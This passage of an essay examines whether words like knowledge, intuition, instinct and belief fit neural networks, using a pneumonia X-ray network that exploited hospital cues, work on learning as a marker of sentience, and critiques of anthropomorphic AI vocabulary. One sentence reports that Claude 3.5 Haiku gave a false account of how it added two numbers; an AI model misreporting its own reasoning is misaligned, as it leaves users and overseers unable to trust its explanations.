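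The original network had apparently learned something about lungs that carried over to Indiana. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, where recognizing the hospital couldn't help, and it did at least as well in Indiana, with 0.815. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is misleading because the 0.931 came partly from mixing two very different hospitals. Saying that the network knew what pneumonia looks like would still require more evidence, such as whether it responds to the diseased part of the lung.

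Calling what the network learned **intuition** leads to a better prediction of the whole result. The hospital is a valid cue as long as all the images come from NIH and Mount Sinai, and a network that uses it will rank those images more accurately, but the cue is useless in Indiana. Someone who thought of the network as having an intuition would have asked beforehand how Indiana differed. She would have been worried to learn that Indiana's images all came from outpatients, whereas most of Mount Sinai's came from patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

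Describing what the network learned as an **instinct** leads to a narrower prediction. If a Mount Sinai token triggers a higher estimate of pneumonia, then pasting the token onto an image from Indiana should raise the estimate, however clear the lungs are. Zech and colleagues didn't run this test, and even a positive result would show an instinct only in a loose sense. The prediction is still useful because it suggests a remedy, cropping out the token. Cropping probably wouldn't have been enough here, because many other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

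Later systems have had mixed results at new hospitals. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that networks lost half their predictive performance on images from new hospital systems. *Development and validation of an abnormality-derived deep-learning diagnostic system* describes a network for lung diseases that performed fairly well at another hospital, with an AUC of 0.841 on X-rays. As late as 2024, *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* criticized the common practice of testing only on images from the same source as the training data. Such tests can't help us choose among the three words, because we would expect a network to do well on them whichever word is right.

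### Relying on a judgement without reasons

It is often reasonable to rely on people who can't explain their judgements. A doctor should take a neonatal nurse's worry seriously if her earlier worries usually proved right. Falchi, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, compares deep learning to intuition and takes a similar view of neural networks. He thinks people can trust a network if they know what it was trained on and have analysed its results in depth, but only for a specific task, context and time.

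By this standard, the hospitals in Indiana could not have relied on the network's record elsewhere. When set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network also flagged about 29% of the images without pneumonia from the hospitals it trained on, and 77% of those from Indiana.

A good track record can also mislead when nothing about the hospital has changed. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable* describes a team trying to predict which pneumonia patients had a low risk of complications, so that hospitals could treat them as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But another method produced rules that people could read, and one rule was to send home patients who also had asthma, although doctors know that such patients are especially vulnerable. In the records, patients with asthma did have fewer complications, probably because doctors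 had given them extra care, which they would have lost if they had been sent home.

The networks may have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing. More tests on past records wouldn't have exposed it, because the pattern held in those records. Even testing at other hospitals can fail to reveal such a problem. Zech and colleagues point out that X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network that had learned to detect the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss the condition in new patients who had no tube yet.

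So a person or network doesn't have to give reasons for a judgement, but someone must have reasons to think that its track record applies to the present case. The X-ray network can't supply those reasons, because it outputs only scores. A language model can write an explanation, but it may be false, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added two numbers was.

That leaves the people involved, who can each answer for a different part. The developer can say where the training images came from and how common the disease was in them. The hospital can test the network on its own patients before using it. The doctor knows the patient's symptoms and history, and Zech and colleagues note that an X-ray is never enough to diagnose pneumonia without these.

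Mental words can make it harder to see who is responsible. "The network knew" suggests that the network could take the blame, as a colleague could, and "it acted on instinct" suggests that nobody could have done anything. Neither conclusion follows. We hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite even if biting is instinctive, because the owner could have foreseen it and used a lead. A developer who knows that a network relies on the hospital's identity is in much the same position, able to foresee errors and guard against them.

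### Learning as a marker of sentience

A different kind of responsibility arises if a system is sentient, meaning it can feel. Many people think we owe something to any being that can suffer. Animals can't tell us whether they do, so researchers need other evidence. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of a book by the biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, explains that they chose learning as their evidence because relying on human-like behaviour would credit too many animals with feelings, while requiring a cortex would credit too few. Only some kinds of learning qualify, though, because people can learn a surprising amount from things they don't consciously perceive.

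Ginsburg and Jablonka's marker is *unlimited associative learning*. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, define it by five abilities. The animal can

1. learn about a combination of features, such as a black-and-yellow buzzing object with a certain smell;
2. learn about things that are entirely new to it;
3. link one learned signal to another, and so build long chains;
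4. connect two events with a gap in time between them;
5. quickly revise how good or bad something is when circumstances change.

They also list eight hallmarks of consciousness, including selective attention, a system for evaluating things, a body that the animal controls, and the ability to tell itself apart from the world. They think most researchers would agree that a living organism with all eight is conscious. They argue that an animal needs all eight to learn in this open-ended way. For example, an animal that couldn't distinguish the effects of its own movements from outside events would keep learning the wrong lessons. They conjecture that most vertebrates, some arthropods such as honey bees, and octopuses and their close relatives have this kind of learning. They treat it as a marker of consciousness, but an animal that lacks it may still be conscious.

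*Designing Brains for Pain* objects that complex learning doesn't require sentience. Its examples include an octopus that learned from electric shocks not to attack a red ball but still approached white ones. Researchers who studied the nerve circuits found that a simple model, in which signals travel in one direction, could account for this learning. Birch and colleagues can reply that the task tests only some of the learning abilities they look for, and that they would want an animal to succeed at several different tasks. They also predict that blindsight patients can't learn in these more demanding ways about anything in the blind part of their visual field. If some patients could, that would be strong evidence against treating these abilities as a marker of sentience.

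A language model seems to pass parts of the test easily, but it only has to work out what follows from some sentences, and it learned from text in which people describe signals, prizes and disappointments. If a user writes that a chime announces a buzzer, that the buzzer announces a prize, and that the prize has become worthless, the model can answer that the chime is no longer worth waiting for. It can give this answer, which looks like chaining signals and revising a value, without hearing the chime, wanting the prize or having a body. An animal has no such shortcut, so its success is evidence of the hallmarks.

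Birch and colleagues say that their claim concerns living organisms, and that a machine with unlimited associative learning would owe this ability to the conscious beings who designed it, just as a computer virus can replicate only because living programmers wrote it. This is a good defence of the marker as a guide to evolution, but it doesn't show that machines feel nothing. An artificial heart also owes its existence to designers, and it still pumps blood. To learn more about a machine, researchers would have to look for the hallmarks directly, and then ask whether those hallmarks are sufficient outside a living body.

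Describing what a network learns as knowledge, intuition or instinct doesn't settle whether the network is sentient. A reliabilist can say that a system knows something without claiming that it feels anything, and a newborn baby can suffer even though it knows very little. Intuition in Simon's sense leaves the question open, but we would have to know that a network has experiences before we could call it intuitive in Bealer's sense. Calling a behavior instinctive doesn't settle the question either. A baby cries from hunger without having learned to, so "it's only instinct" would be a poor reason to ignore signs of suffering in an animal or a machine.

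### Should we use these words for machines?

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND", which he called "wishful mnemonics", and then believed that the programs understood. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his advice to call the part "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it did some understanding. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* quotes a similar example, in which a program seems much less impressive when it records that happiness is a G1073 than when it records that happiness is a state of mind.

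Mitchell thinks the habit has survived, partly in the names of tests. When programs outscored people on a "reading comprehension" test, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. She argues that such words mislead the public, even if researchers mean them as shorthand, and can also unconsciously influence how experts think about their own systems.

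However, McDermott was criticising names that programmers chose in advance, and nobody labels part of a neural network "rook" before training it. Lin and colleagues had experimental evidence for the name they gave the rook pattern in BT4. McDermott allowed for such evidence, since he thought a researcher was begging the question only "until proven innocent". His test still works well for claims about a whole system. If we replace "knowledge of pneumonia" with "G0034" when we describe the X-ray network, we have to show that G0034 carries over to Indiana before we can call it knowledge.

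LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) describe a more recent version of the problem in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* and call it "glosslighting". A word such as "hallucination" has a narrow technical meaning and a much richer everyday one. Researchers and companies benefit from the everyday meaning and can retreat to the technical one when someone objects, even if they never intended to deceive. LaCroix and colleagues give "introspection" as an example, and note that papers on it use scare quotes and footnotes to disclaim its everyday connotations.

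The critics are right that definitions in footnotes rarely make it into headlines. But if a careful definition counts as a retreat, it is hard to see how anyone could use a familiar word honestly. It seems fairer to ask whether an experiment could have counted against the word. In Lindsey's experiments, for example, a high rate of false alarms would have been a reason to stop talking about introspection.

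Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives milder advice. He imagines Alice asking her friend Bob, and then a program called BOT, which country is south of Rwanda. Both correctly answer Burundi. Bob can check his answer by looking at a map or arguing with a friend, whereas the language model inside BOT only predicts which words are likely to come next. Shanahan accepts saying that the model "encodes" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but not that it really knows where Burundi is. He doesn't mind people saying that their phone "thinks" they are in the car park, because nobody takes the word seriously.

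Shanahan (2024) explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that he is discussing when a word is appropriate, not what machines ultimately are. He was not claiming, as some readers thought, that language models can never have beliefs. We learn to use "belief" for creatures that can check whether a pot is full of water and then change what they say and do. The word therefore needs fewer caveats for systems that can see, use tools or control a robot. Many systems in 2026 can search the web and run code to check their answers, so by his standard his warning applies less to them than it did to BOT.

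A prisoner with no access to maps can still know where Burundi is, which might suggest that checking doesn't matter so much. Shanahan could answer that the word "know" already applies to her because she has spent a lifetime finding things out in other ways and correcting mistakes.

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, object to calling networks mysterious. They argue that engineers designed the mechanism and know what it is for and what function it is supposed to approximate. People can't fully predict pendulums or databases either, and nobody calls those mysterious. They think calling networks mysterious helps to sell AI. They are right that gaps in our understanding of a network are not evidence that it has a mind.

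But Guest and colleagues' list leaves out something important, which is how a particular trained network reaches its answers. Two networks could have the same design, training rule and purpose, yet one could detect pneumonia from the lungs while the other relied partly on which hospital the X-ray came from. A doctor who knew everything on the list still wouldn't know which one she was using. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that safety requires this kind of understanding of how a trained system is organised and works as a whole. We can admit that we lack it without suggesting that we could never gain it.

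Other philosophers would keep the mental words and apply them to machines, as Paul does with instrumental belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many existing theories already allow this for language agents, which are programs that use a language model to pursue goals. If having a belief means being disposed to act and reason in certain ways, or having a state that plays a certain role in a larger system, a language agent can have beliefs and desires. On these theories, refusing to use the words for a machine that meets the conditions would be arbitrary. This could matter morally even if the machine feels nothing, because some philosophers think that frustrating someone's desires can be bad for them whether or not they feel it.

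Critics usually reply that the theories may be too permissive. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against inferring a mind from good performance without adequate evidence. It allows that a machine might have a very non-human mind, but points out that familiar behaviour would then be an unreliable guide to it. Defenders of the wider usage can answer that they do require evidence of the right dispositions or roles.

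Old words can also cause practical problems, because people may carry their old expectations over to the new cases. Someone who hears that a chatbot believes her story may expect it to remember the story next week. These expectations can fade over time. A "computer" was once a person who did calculations for a living, and nobody now expects a computer to get tired. But it is much less obvious which expectations to drop for a machine that believes something than for one that calculates.
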